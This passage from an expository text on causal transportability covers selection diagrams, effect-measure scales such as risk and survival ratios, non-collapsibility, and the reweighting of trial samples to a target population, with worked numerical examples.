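The source experiment supplies the last expression. If 60% of the people assigned a low-fat diet reach low cholesterol, and 6% both reach low cholesterol and develop heart failure, the risk of heart failure at low cholesterol is 6/60, or 10%. The risk at a given cholesterol level should be the same for every assigned diet, so comparing diets is a partial check on the assumptions. If a gene affected both cholesterol and heart failure, step 2 would fail, and randomizing diet would not be enough.

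An experiment of this kind can also settle the effect in the source without settling it in the target. Suppose cholesterol damages the heart through plaque W in the arteries, and plaque forms more readily in one population than in the other. The formula becomes

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | x, w, do(z)) P*(w | x, z)

The target's records now have to show how much plaque people have at each combination of cholesterol and diet. Bareinboim and Pearl give a complete algorithm for this problem too, so if it fails, the permitted experiments and the target's records are not enough to determine the effect in the target.

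### Two experiments that work only together

Having several sources can help even if none of them would be enough alone. In *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) consider a drug X that changes a biomarker Z, which in turn affects survival Y. Source A differs from the target in how the biomarker affects survival, and source B differs in how the drug affects the biomarker:

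```
Source A:   X → Z → Y ← S

Source B:   X → Z → Y
                ↑
                S
```

Suppose also that unmeasured common causes, left out of the drawing, connect the drug to both the biomarker and survival. The target's records then can't supply either step. But source A's experiment on the drug gives the first step, and an experiment in source B that sets the biomarker directly gives the second:

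P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_A(z | do(x)) P_B(y | do(z))

These invented figures show how much the combination can matter:

| | Drug's effect on the share with a healthy biomarker | Effect of a healthy biomarker on survival | Drug's effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | +50 points | +10 points | +5 points |
| Source B | +20 points | +40 points | +8 points |
| Target | +50 points, from A | +40 points, from B | +20 points |

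Any weighted average of 5 and 8 lies between them, so statistical pooling of the two overall effects could not have given the answer, 20. Getting that answer requires knowing which step each source shares with the target. Given that knowledge, Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm for several sources is again complete.

A source can contribute even if it has only records. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a case with two sources. The first has no experiments, but its records show how an intermediate variable normally behaves. The second has an experiment that sets this variable, which nobody can manipulate in the target. The variable's mechanism is different in the second source, but this doesn't matter because the experiment overrides it.

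### What the theory takes for granted

All these results assume that the settings have the same variables and the same diagram, and that each intervention means the same thing in every setting. The shared diagram is the mildest of these assumptions. Bareinboim and Pearl note that even the arrows may differ if the analyst starts from the target's diagram and adds selection nodes to it.

The third assumption can fail without anyone noticing. "Exercise at least 15 minutes a day" might mean walking in one city and swimming in another, so do(x) would refer to two different treatments. Bareinboim and Pearl cite work showing that this is also a form of the transport problem. An analyst who treats it that way still has to find out which version of the treatment people in each city follow.

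Differences in the measured variables are harder to handle, because the formulas have no term for a quantity that only one study measured. Researchers in causal abstraction study maps that turn a detailed causal model into a coarser one while preserving its causes and effects. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) extends these maps so that several detailed models can each describe part of one coarse model. In the paper's example, one team has modelled deer, squirrels, berry bushes and hunting by humans, and another has modelled wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The coarse model has humans, predators, deer and squirrels, so the map adds red deer to fallow deer and wolves to eagles.

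A map of this kind is consistent if intervening in the detailed model and then adding up gives the same result as adding up and then intervening in the coarse model. This is a demanding condition. If wolves kill deer and eagles don't, ten wolves and ten eagles are both "ten predators" but have different effects on the deer. Setting the number of predators to ten in the coarse model is then ambiguous, so the predator variable would have to record more than a total.

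Schooltink and Zennaro prove that if the diagrams match in the right way, some consistent coarse model exists. They don't prove that it is the only one, and they give an example in which consistent maps don't determine a unique answer. They conjecture that the answer is unique if at least one detailed model constrains every arrow and dashed arc in the coarse diagram.

The evidence that merging data this way helps comes from a simulation, which estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels from 2,000 observations from one model and 4,000 from the other. The estimates' divergence from the true distribution was 0.34 and 0.77 for the separate datasets and 0.22 for the merged one. The simulation tested how well the method describes the ecosystem, not how well it predicts the effects of an intervention. Because all the detailed models have to fit the same coarse model, the method handles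 differences in what researchers measured but not differences in how two populations respond.

By contrast, *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* keeps the variables the same and uses a map to represent the mechanisms that differ. An exact map would carry every effect from source to target at once, but one may not exist even when several of the effects have their own formulas. The best approximate map still gives a range for each effect, even when sID finds no formula for it or there are no data from the target. However, the analyst must state how far the mechanisms could have shifted.

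*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* proves when an exact map exists and that the ranges are valid for every target within the stated distance. The practical algorithm is for linear models with additive noise. On simulated data and one real ecological dataset, the ranges contained the true effect when the allowed shift was as large as the actual one. Some ranges were too wide to be useful unless the analyst also specified the direction of the shift.

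### Learning by trial and error in a new place

In the problems so far, researchers could only observe the target. Sometimes they can also act there, one decision at a time, and learn from the results. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action, sees the reward and tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Data from elsewhere could help the learner avoid many poor choices, but it could also mislead the learner into making them.

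*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) illustrates the danger with a blood pressure drug tested in Houston and considered for Boston. In a simplified version, people with a hidden trait do well only without the drug, and everyone else does well only with it. If 40% of people in Houston have the trait, 60% do well with the drug and 40% do well without it. If 70% of people in Boston have the trait, only 30% do well with the drug and 70% do well without it, so the drug is the better choice in Houston but not in Boston.

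The learner may also see only a proxy for the characteristic that matters, as when language skill stands in for age. *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (2025) addresses the case where the source data include the characteristic itself, but the learner in the target sees only the proxy before each choice. The problem is then to estimate each action's effect at a given value of the proxy in the target, since the source's figure for the same value may be wrong there.

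Before the learner acts, Park and Lee's method splits each action's expected reward into factors, much as sID does, and fills in the ones that some source can supply. The source data may still bound a missing factor, which gives a range for the expected reward. In one example from their 2026 paper, with rewards between 0 and 1, the ranges guarantee that one of six actions averages at least 0.83 and that two others average no more than 0.80, so the learner can discard those two without trying them. It then explores the other four, never assuming that an action's expected reward is above the top of its range.

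Park and Lee prove that the ranges contain the true average rewards and that discarding actions this way never removes the best one. They also prove that expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. All three results require a correct selection diagram and exact knowledge of the source probabilities. With a small source dataset, an estimated range could exclude the true average reward, and the learner might then discard the best action.

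The 2026 paper also corrects the 2025 one. It changes the assumptions of the proposition behind the ranges and replaces the regret guarantee and the simulation results. One refinement caps the reward the learner expects at the best it could get if it could also manipulate the off-limits variables. The 2025 simulations seemed to show that this cap speeds up learning, but Park and Lee now say that the original task did not establish that. They redesigned the task to isolate the cap's effect, again in a simulated environment whose mechanisms they specified.

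## Does it matter whether an effect is stated as a difference or a ratio?

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug usually has a published effect, such as "halves the risk", and a rough idea of the patient's baseline risk, which is the risk without the drug, but seldom has a selection diagram. The commentary *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) notes that the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines, two standard manuals on using medical evidence, tell clinicians to combine the published effect with the baseline risk. A doctor who does so assumes that the risk ratio, the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it, is the same for this patient as in the trial.

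Assuming that a treatment has the same effect in a new setting can lead to different predictions depending on whether the effect is stated as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of some harm from 10% to 5% in a trial, and the baseline risk in the target setting is 40%. The risk with treatment in the target setting would be 35% if the risk difference stays the same, but 20% if the risk ratio does.

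| What stays constant | Value in the trial | Predicted risk with treatment in the target | Predicted benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −5 points | 35% | 5 |
| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 20% | 20 |
| Odds ratio | 0.47 | 24% | 16 |
| Survival ratio | 1.06 | 37% | 3 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. The survival ratio is the chance of avoiding the harm with treatment divided by the chance without it, and epidemiologists use the name even when the harm isn't death. The predictions agree if the treatment has no effect or the baseline risks are equal. Here the largest predicted benefit is six times the smallest. Some scales can also give impossible answers, as when a constant risk difference of −5 percentage points turns a baseline risk of 2% into a predicted risk of −3%.

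The transport formulas in the earlier sections avoid this problem because they carry over the risk with treatment and the risk without it separately. If 70-year-olds in two cities have the same risk with treatment and the same risk without it, their risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio are the same too. The choice of scale matters when baseline risks differ for reasons nobody has measured.

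### Why the baseline risk is higher

The right scale depends partly on where the extra risk in the target comes from. Suppose the treatment is an antibiotic, the harm is death, and half of all patients carry a strain of bacteria that the drug kills. In the trial, the infection is the only cause of death, and it kills 10% of untreated patients and 5% of treated ones.

If 40% of untreated patients in the target die because the same infection is deadlier there, the drug still saves half of those who would have died, so the risk with treatment is 20%, as a constant risk ratio predicts. If instead the infection is no deadlier but another danger independently kills a third of the patients, then 2/3 × 90% = 60% survive without the drug and 2/3 × 95% = 63% survive with it. The risk with treatment is then 37%, as a constant survival ratio predicts. The drug works the same way in both cases, and the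 baseline risk is the same.

The first case follows an example from Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*. The risk ratio stays constant there because the susceptible strain is equally common in both populations, a patient's strain is unrelated to their baseline risk, and the drug kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. If the last condition fails, the error can be serious. For example, a treatment might prevent 95% of the harms that would have happened but cause the harm in 1% of people who would otherwise have escaped it. This treatment would about double the risk in a population with a baseline risk of 0.5% and cut it by about three quarters in one with a baseline risk of 5%. A doctor who applied the first population's risk ratio to the second would withhold a very good treatment.

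For treatments that cause harm, a constant survival ratio is usually more plausible than a constant risk ratio. In 1958, the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed using the risk ratio when a treatment lowers risk and the survival ratio when it raises risk. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, explain the reasoning with penicillin, which sometimes causes anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. If a fixed share of people carry a gene that makes them react to penicillin, the drug harms a fixed share of those who would otherwise have had no reaction, and the survival ratio is constant. For a similar mechanism to keep the risk ratio constant, a gene would have to protect its carriers from anaphylaxis due to any cause, including peanuts and bee stings, but only if they don't take penicillin.

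The choice of measure can change a clinical decision. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite an Israeli study that reported a risk ratio of 3.2 for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after a Covid-19 vaccine. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, a constant risk ratio predicts a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while a constant survival ratio predicts about 1.003%. The second figure would be too low if whatever makes this patient prone to myocarditis also makes them more likely to react to the vaccine.

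Sheps's rule has an exception. Huitfeldt and colleagues don't recommend the risk ratio for preventive treatments when the outcome is death from any cause, because hardly any treatment could protect a person against every cause of death.

### Effect measures or mechanisms?

Huitfeldt and several co-authors have also criticized selection diagrams. In a blog post, *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019), Huitfeldt wrote that Pearl and Bareinboim's approach "throws the baby out with the bathwater." Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* that an analyst who transports whole risks has to adjust for every cause of the outcome that differs between the settings. An analyst who transports a risk ratio instead has to adjust only for characteristics that change the ratio, which are usually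 far fewer.

Huitfeldt gives the example of a trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease in men. He argues that to extend this finding to women with a selection diagram, researchers would have to measure every cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes. This is a little unfair, because researchers convinced that homeopathy does nothing would leave out the arrow from homeopathy to heart disease, and the diagram would then imply no effect in women either.

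His other example is harder. In an imaginary Russian trial, 1% of people die within a year if they don't play Russian roulette and 18% die if they do. In Norway the baseline risk is 0.5%. A constant risk ratio predicts that 9% of Norwegian players would die, and a constant survival ratio predicts about 17%. The second prediction is clearly better, because the survival ratio is roughly 5/6, the share of empty chambers in the revolver. A standard selection diagram yields no prediction, because unmeasured causes of death differ between the countries.

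Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, agree that a selection node pointing straight at death rules out transport. They therefore draw a finer diagram, with separate variables for a person's prior health and for bad luck in the game, and point the selection node only at health. They also add a rule that the arrows can't express, which is that a person dies if either cause strikes. In their version, 1% of non-players and 17.5% of players die in Los Angeles, and the baseline risk in New York is 5%. The calculation has three steps:

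1. In Los Angeles, the game kills (17.5 − 1)/99 = 1/6 of the people who would otherwise have lived.
2. This share is the same in New York, because the revolvers are the same and bad luck has nothing to do with health.
3. In New York, 5% die anyway and the game kills 1/6 of the other 95%, which makes 20.8%.

A constant survival ratio gives the same answer. Both sides assume that people who would have had the same outcome without treatment respond alike, on average, in both places. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson had already proposed this key assumption and also justified it by appealing to mechanisms. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the diagram helps.

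Cinelli and Pearl show that if the treatment might also save some people, New York's figure lies between 16.8% and 20.8%. The range is narrow because the two baseline risks are close. They also show that a second trial can replace the assumption that the treatment saves nobody. If 10% of non-players and 25% of players die in Chicago, the two trials together imply that the game saves no one and kills 1/6 of those who would otherwise survive. If Chicago's baseline risk were 5% instead, the equations would require a negative probability, which would mean that the cities don't share a mechanism.

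The diagram also shows when the shortcut fails. Adding causes of death that the treatment can't prevent opens a path through a collider, and the shared assumption no longer follows. This happened in the antibiotic example, where an unrelated danger made the constant risk ratio wrong. Huitfeldt is right that the standard diagram gives no answer in cases where doctors can reasonably extrapolate, but a ratio alone doesn't show when it will stop being constant.

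### Odds ratios and hazard ratios

Odds ratios have a further problem. Suppose a trial enrols equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk patients and randomizes within each group:

| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 50% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| High-risk patients | 80% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Everyone | 65% | 35% | 0.29 | 0.54 |

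The odds ratio is 0.25 in both groups but 0.29 for everyone together, so no weighted average of the group odds ratios can equal the overall one. Statisticians call such a measure non-collapsible. Confounding does not cause this difference, because the trial is randomized. The overall risk ratio, by contrast, lies between the two group risk ratios.

This affects transport even when the odds ratio is the same for every kind of patient. If the target contained only low-risk patients, the true odds ratio would be 0.25. An analyst who used the trial's overall odds ratio of 0.29 would predict a risk of 22.5% with treatment, when the true risk is 20%. The overall odds ratio depends on the trial's mix of patients, even if they differ only in characteristics that don't modify the odds ratio.

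Huitfeldt and colleagues use the same property to prove that no mechanism of the antibiotic kind can keep an odds ratio constant, except in trivial cases. Suppose the two rows of patients are two towns, and whatever makes people respond to the treatment is equally common in both. It is then equally common in the towns combined. If equal shares of responders guaranteed equal odds ratios, the combined odds ratio would also be 0.25, but it is 0.29. The trivial exceptions are when the treatment does nothing, or when the towns have identical risks, in which case every other measure is constant too.

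Hazard ratios, which many cancer trials report, are also non-collapsible. A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it. High-risk patients tend to have the event early, and sooner in the untreated group, so after a few years the patients remaining in the two groups are no longer alike. Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials*, measured the resulting error in a simulation where the treatment had the same hazard ratio for every kind of patient. The estimated benefit was off by 0.5% when the characteristics that differed between trial and target had a moderate influence on survival, and 12% too high when their influence was strong.

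### What the new methods need

Several methods published in 2026 transport a relative effect and combine it with outcomes from the target. They differ in which outcomes they need.

Shook-Sa and colleagues estimate a treatment's benefit in a target population by working backwards from a published ratio and the records of people there who received the treatment. If 20% of treated patients die and the risk ratio is 0.5, then 40% would have died untreated, so the treatment lowered their risk by 20 percentage points. A similar formula handles hazard ratios, provided the ratio stays constant over time. They applied it to 22,726 English women diagnosed with early breast cancer by the age of 50 who had probably received hormone-blocking therapy. The hazard ratio, 0.68, came from 20 trials of the drug tamoxifen. The women's risk of dying from breast cancer within 15 years was 18.3%, and the method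 estimates that treatment had lowered it by 7.3 points. The estimated benefit was 4.4 points for women with the smallest tumours and 12.7 points for those with the largest. Assuming a hazard ratio of 0.73 instead would reduce the overall estimate to 5.9 points, and assuming 0.63 would raise it to 9.2. Non-collapsibility is a concern because the spread of cancer to the lymph nodes strongly affects survival and may have been more or less common in the trials than among these women.

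Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, start from untreated people instead. They assume that the risk ratio is the same in both settings for people with the same measured characteristics z:

Risk with treatment in the target = Σ_z RR(z) × P*(y | do(no treatment), z) × P*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial. The second requires outcome records for untreated people in the target population, and no unmeasured confounding between them and everyone else.

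Robertson and colleagues applied this to a trial of lung cancer screening with 51,274 participants, which compared CT scans with chest X-rays. The target was 951 eligible people from a national American survey, interviewed before CT screening was widely available. The survey recorded deaths, which let the researchers check the more common method, which assumes that people with the same measured characteristics have the same risks in both settings. That method predicted that 8.7% of unscreened people would die within six years, but 15.0% did. The trial's participants were evidently healthier in ways that age, smoking history and recorded illnesses didn't capture.

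This mistake can't arise with the risk-ratio method, because the 15.0% comes directly from the survey. The match with the observed baseline risk is therefore no evidence that the risk ratio carries over. With a ratio of 0.92, the method gives an estimate that CT screening would lower the risk of death by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 in the trial. But the outcome is death from any cause, which Huitfeldt and colleagues exclude from Sheps's rule. Screening can't prevent most deaths from heart disease. If causes like heart disease account for the extra deaths in the survey, a constant survival ratio is the better guess, and the benefit would be only about 0.5 points.

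A third method needs two trials that share a treatment. *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (Ung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the psoriasis drug etanercept with placebo by using one trial that compared etanercept with another drug, ustekinumab, and a second that compared ustekinumab with placebo. An analyst who assumes that similar patients have the same average outcomes in both trials can compare the etanercept and placebo groups directly. A weaker assumption is that similar patients have the same treatment effects in both trials, but the analyst then also needs the ustekinumab groups to link the two comparisons. The main results use differences, and a supplement covers ratios.

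### Do relative effects stay constant?

The evidence is mixed on whether relative effects vary less with baseline risk than absolute effects do. Shook-Sa and colleagues cite four studies, published between 1998 and 2021, in support of this claim, but also a 2024 study by Murad and colleagues, which found that relative effects often don't carry over between populations with different baseline risks. The scales are also hard to compare. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson point out that when an outcome is rare, every survival ratio is close to 1, so large differences between populations may show up only in the second or third decimal place.

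Three trials of vitamin A supplements for children allow a small test of whether each measure stays constant across populations. Cinelli and Pearl used a trial in Aceh, Indonesia, to predict the result of another in West Java, where untreated children died more than four times as often as in Aceh. The table uses the published counts to show what each measure would predict if it were constant.

| | Deaths without vitamin A | Deaths with vitamin A |
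|---|---|---|
| Aceh, observed | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| West Java, constant risk difference | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| West Java, constant survival ratio | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| West Java, constant risk ratio | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| West Java, constant odds ratio | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| West Java, observed | 4.6% | 3.2% |

The risk ratio did well, which is consistent with Sheps's rule for a preventive treatment, but the odds ratio did equally well because deaths were rare. Cinelli and Pearl's model, which assumes that vitamin A prevents the same share of deaths in both places and causes none, predicted 3.3%, with an interval from 2.5% to 4.4% that includes all four predictions. They also correctly predicted the result of the third trial, in Nepal, but its baseline risk was so close to Aceh's that the scales gave nearly the same predictions. They advise caution in applying these results in places where measles and diarrhoea,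 the diseases through which vitamin A is thought to save lives, are not the main causes of death.

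## How is a trial sample reweighted to match a target population?

In the Los Angeles example, the effect in New York followed from the trial's effect in each age group and New York's mix of ages. Real trials record many characteristics, and too few participants share any one combination for analysts to estimate a separate effect for each one. Instead, analysts usually either weight the participants so that the trial sample resembles the target population, or fit a model to the trial data and use it to predict outcomes for people in the target population. Both methods require individual records from the trial, but they require only people's characteristics from the target population, not their outcomes.

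### What the calculation assumes

The covariates are the characteristics, such as age and sex, that researchers recorded in both settings before treatment began. The calculation is valid if five things are true:

- The trial is sound on its own terms, so comparing its treated and untreated participants gives the effect on them.
- People with the same covariates have the same average effect in both settings. This is conditional invariance, which statisticians also call exchangeability over participation.
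- Every kind of person found in the target has some chance of appearing in the trial. This is positivity, or overlap.
- The treatment is the same in both settings.
- Taking part in a trial does not itself change the treatment's effect.

Random assignment supports only the first of these. Conditional invariance holds if the covariates form an S-admissible set, but it can also hold when they don't. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate of 70-year-olds from 50% to 60% in the trial and would raise it from 30% to 40% in the target. The recovery rates differ, but the effect is 10 percentage points in both. This is the weaker of the two assumptions in the psoriasis comparison by Ung and colleagues, and under it alone the trial can't reliably estimate the target's recovery rates.

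Positivity requires the trial to include every type of person found in the target population, so a trial without teenagers can't be reweighted to a population that has them. The trial can also include people outside the target population. If it enrolled teenagers along with adults, it can still inform a decision about adults, because the teenagers get a weight of zero.

The requirement that the treatment be the same depends partly on how the question is worded. Webster-Clark and colleagues point out that analysts can ask what would happen if the target population received exactly the version used in the trial. The answer may be correct but of little use to a clinic that can't provide that version.

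The last condition gets less attention. In a trial, nurses may phone participants every week, and doctors may check on them more often than on ordinary patients. Chiu and Dahabreh (2026), in *Comparing randomized trials*, call the consequences of this extra contact trial engagement effects. If the phone calls raise recovery by 5 points with or without the drug, the difference between the groups doesn't change. If the calls work mainly by reminding people to take the drug, the drug will look more effective in the trial than it would outside. Weighting by age or sex can't correct this, because every participant got the calls.

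Chiu and Dahabreh show that the usual conditions are enough to identify the treatment's effect in the target population under the source trial's conditions, including its phone calls. They compare pairs of trials and give three assumptions, each weaker than the one before, under which this effect equals the one measured in the second trial. The first is that participation has no effect of its own, the second is that it has the same effect in both trials, and the third is that its effects may differ between the trials but don't depend on the treatment. When the target is ordinary care, where nobody is in a trial, the second assumption becomes the same as the first. The third can still hold, but whether it does depends on the scale used to measure the effect. For example, if the calls add 5 percentage points to the risk in both groups, the risk ratio changes but the risk difference doesn't.

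### Inverse odds weights

Let P(z) be the share of trial participants with covariates z, and P*(z) the share of people in the target with the same covariates. Each participant gets the weight

w(z) = P*(z) / P(z)

Groups that are scarcer in the trial than in the target count for more, and groups that are too common count for less. The weighted average effect in the trial is then

Σ_z P(z) w(z) × effect(z) = Σ_z P*(z) × effect(z)

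because P(z) cancels. The right-hand side is what the transport formula for age gives when one subtracts its result without treatment from its result with treatment.

Suppose the Los Angeles trial had 1,000 participants, 700 young and 300 old, and New York is 40% young and 60% old. The weights are 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 for the young and 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the old. The 700 young participants now count as 400 people and the 300 old ones as 600. With effects of 2 and 10 points, the weighted average is (400 × 2 + 600 × 10)/1,000 = 6.8 points, the same as before.

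Counting people in each group stops working when there are many covariates. Webster-Clark and colleagues carried a breast cancer trial over to a national registry using eight covariates, which in the categories they tabulate allow 1,536 combinations for 3,487 trial participants. Most combinations would contain one woman or none. Analysts therefore pool the trial and target samples and fit a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts from a person's covariates which sample they belong to. Bayes' rule turns the model's predictions into weights:

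w(z) = [P(target | z) / P(trial | z)] × [P(trial) / P(target)]

The first factor is the inverse of the odds of being in the trial, which gives these weights their name. The second is the same for everyone and cancels when the analyst divides by the total weight. If researchers pooled the 1,000 trial participants with a sample of 2,000 New Yorkers, 800 young and 1,200 old, the inverse odds would be 800/700 = 1.14 for the young and 1,200/300 = 4 for the old. Multiplying both by the second factor, 1,000/2,000, gives 0.57 and 2 again.

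A slightly different weight applies when the participants come from the target population. *Data integration in causal inference* explains that weighting by the inverse probability of participation, 1/p, extends the result to participants and non-participants together, while weighting by the inverse odds, (1 − p)/p, extends it to the non-participants alone. The first weight is larger by exactly one because it counts the participant as well as the non-participants they represent.

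Weighting costs precision, because the result leans on fewer people. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (700 × 0.57² + 300 × 2²), or 700 if the weights are not rounded. If outcomes vary about equally among the young and the old, the weighted estimate is about as precise as an unweighted one from 700 people, and its margin of error is about 20% wider than the original trial's. Precision falls quickly as the trial sample and target population become less alike. With only 20 old participants in 1,000, each would need a weight of 30 and the effective sample size would be 55.

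Weighting can also magnify chance imbalances left by randomization. Suppose 12% of the treated group and 8% of an equally large control group are old, and the target population is 60% old. After weighting, the treated group is 65% old and the control group 54%, so the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 11. Webster-Clark and colleagues addressed this by fitting separate weights for each treatment group, which brings both to the target.

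The analyst can easily check the weights by comparing the weighted trial with the target one covariate at a time. Webster-Clark and colleagues' first model failed this check, especially on age, so they added terms that let age interact with the other covariates. Even then, the weights overcorrected the share of women with no cancer in their lymph nodes, which was 91% in the trial and 83% among the registry patients, but 78% in the weighted trial. A good match on every recorded covariate also doesn't show that the unrecorded ones match.

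### Modelling the outcome instead

The alternative leaves the trial sample as it is. The analyst uses the trial to fit a model g₁(z) that predicts the outcome of a treated person with covariates z, and a model g₀(z) for an untreated person. Both models then predict an outcome for each of the n* people in the target sample, and the estimated effect is the average difference:

(1/n*) Σ_j [g₁(z_j) − g₀(z_j)]

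With age as the only covariate and a separate prediction for each age group, this also gives 6.8 points. The methods give different results when the models have to simplify. A participation model may omit the fact that, among older women, only those living alone were unlikely to join. An outcome model may represent the benefit as rising steadily with age when it actually levels off. Analysts can check an outcome model against the trial's results, as Webster-Clark and colleagues did, but a model that fits the trial's mostly young participants may still predict poorly for older people.

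They illustrate both methods with a breast cancer trial that enrolled women between 2002 and 2010 and compared two kinds of chemotherapy after surgery, paclitaxel and a combination known as AC. The target population was 46,739 women diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. Of these women, 60% were over 60, compared with 26% in the trial.

| | Extra deaths within six years with paclitaxel (points) | 95% interval |
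|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 1.3 | −0.5 to 3.2 |
| Weighted to the registry | 2.4 | −0.3 to 5.5 |
| Outcome model | 2.6 | −0.1 to 5.4 |

The two methods nearly agree, which is mildly reassuring about the models. Their agreement is not evidence for conditional invariance, because both methods assume it. The intervals are also more than 50% wider than the trial's, so the data still don't rule out that the two treatments are equally good, even though the estimate doubled.

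### Doubly robust estimators

An analyst who is unsure which model to trust can combine them. For treatment x, a doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's average prediction for the target, and then adds a correction for the errors that the model makes in the trial:

M(x) = (1/n*) Σ_j g_x(z_j) + Σ_i w(z_i) [y_i − g_x(z_i)] / Σ_i w(z_i)

The first sum runs over the target sample and the others over the trial participants who received x. The estimated effect is M(1) − M(0). This version assumes that everyone in the trial had the same chance of treatment. If that chance varied with the covariates, each weight must also be divided by it.

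If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero for every kind of participant, so the correction also averages zero, even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are right, the weighted average of the errors estimates the model's average error in the target population, and adding it corrects the estimate. In the age example, suppose the outcome model ignores age and predicts the trial's average effect of 4.4 points for everyone. This prediction is 2.4 points too high for the young and 5.6 too low for the old. With the correct weights, the correction is 0.4 × (−2.4) + 0.6 × 5.6 = 2.4 points, which raises the estimate from 4.4 to 6.8.

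| | Outcome model includes age | Outcome model ignores age |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Equal weights for everyone | 6.8 | 4.4 |

The estimator is consistent if either the participation model or the outcome model is right, meaning it approaches the true effect as the samples grow, but it returns the original trial result if both are wrong. Webster-Clark and colleagues add that doubly robust estimators work with flexible machine-learning models, which makes a badly wrong model less likely. A related method, targeted maximum likelihood estimation, uses the participation model to adjust the outcome model's predictions and never produces an impossible answer, such as a risk difference above 100 percentage points.

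The guarantee applies to large samples, but trials are often small. Zou and colleagues simulated trials of 150 people whose covariates differed sharply from the target's. In the version with linear outcomes, weighting alone left about half of the trial's bias, and the doubly robust estimator left about 30%. The doubly robust estimator's 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 37% of the runs. The intervals from their own method, described below with its application, contained the true effect in 95% of the runs but were about twice as wide.

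### Which covariates to include

To estimate a difference in risk, the analyst needs to weight on only the effect modifiers whose distribution differs between the settings. Adding another characteristic reduces precision, and the loss can be severe if that characteristic strongly predicts who joins a trial.

Suppose 90% of the trial's participants live near the clinic but 30% of the target population does, and that distance is unrelated to age or to the treatment's effect. Adding distance to the weights multiplies the weight of each nearby participant by 1/3 and that of each distant one by 7. The estimate is still right on average, but the effective sample size falls from 700 to 140. A model that predicts participation very well can therefore be a bad choice for reweighting.

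Including characteristics that predict the outcome without modifying the effect can make an outcome model more precise, even when the weights can leave them out. For odds ratios and hazard ratios, the weights may have to include them too, because those measures are non-collapsible.

It is difficult to know which characteristics modify the effect. Webster-Clark and colleagues say that this knowledge may not be available, and that in practice the choice of variables often reflects sample size and the available data. In their example, they used every variable related to the outcome that both datasets contained. This lowers the risk of missing a modifier but makes it more likely that some combination of covariates never occurs in the trial.

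The covariates must also mean the same thing in both datasets. HER2 is a protein that some breast tumours overproduce, and doctors tested for it less often when the trial was enrolling. HER2 status was unknown for 53% of the trial's patients and 10% of the registry's, so Webster-Clark and colleagues merged "unknown" with "negative". The merged group probably includes a larger share of HER2-positive tumours in the trial than in the registry, so the same label describes a different mix of people in each, as with language skill and age.

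### When the trial has nobody like them

Positivity can fail because a small trial happened to enrol nobody from some part of the target population, in which case a larger trial would help. It can also fail because the trial's rules excluded those people. No amount of data from the same trial will fix that, so the analyst has to compromise.

Researchers can narrow the target population. If the trial excluded people over 80 and they make up 10% of the target, researchers can estimate the effect for the other 90% and say so. This estimate is as sound as before, but it doesn't cover people over 80, and a health service that treats everyone still has to decide how to treat them.

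Trimming is more common and less transparent. The analyst caps the largest weights or drops the people who would get them. *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population*, which applied the results of the American lung-screening trial to a survey population, trimmed the weights at the 99th percentile. A cap that affects so few weights may do little harm. But in the trial with only 20 old participants, a cap that lowered their weights from 30 to 10 would triple the effective sample size from 55 to 166 while reducing the share of old people in the weighted sample from 60% to 33%. The estimated effect would be 4.7 points, when the true effect in the target is 6.8, because the estimate would be for a population that is one-third old, which matches neither the trial nor the target.

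Overlap weights go further in this direction. They were designed for comparing treated and untreated people in observational data, and they give the most weight to the kinds of people found in both groups. Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025), in *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations*, object that such methods gain precision by answering a question that may not be the one the researchers asked. Their compromise is to make both the treated and the control group match the target on effect modifiers, but only match each other on all other covariates. If nobody in the trial lives far from the clinic, but distance doesn't modify the effect, the analyst can leave distance unmatched to the target and still answer the original question. If distance does modify the effect, the estimate applies to a somewhat different population.

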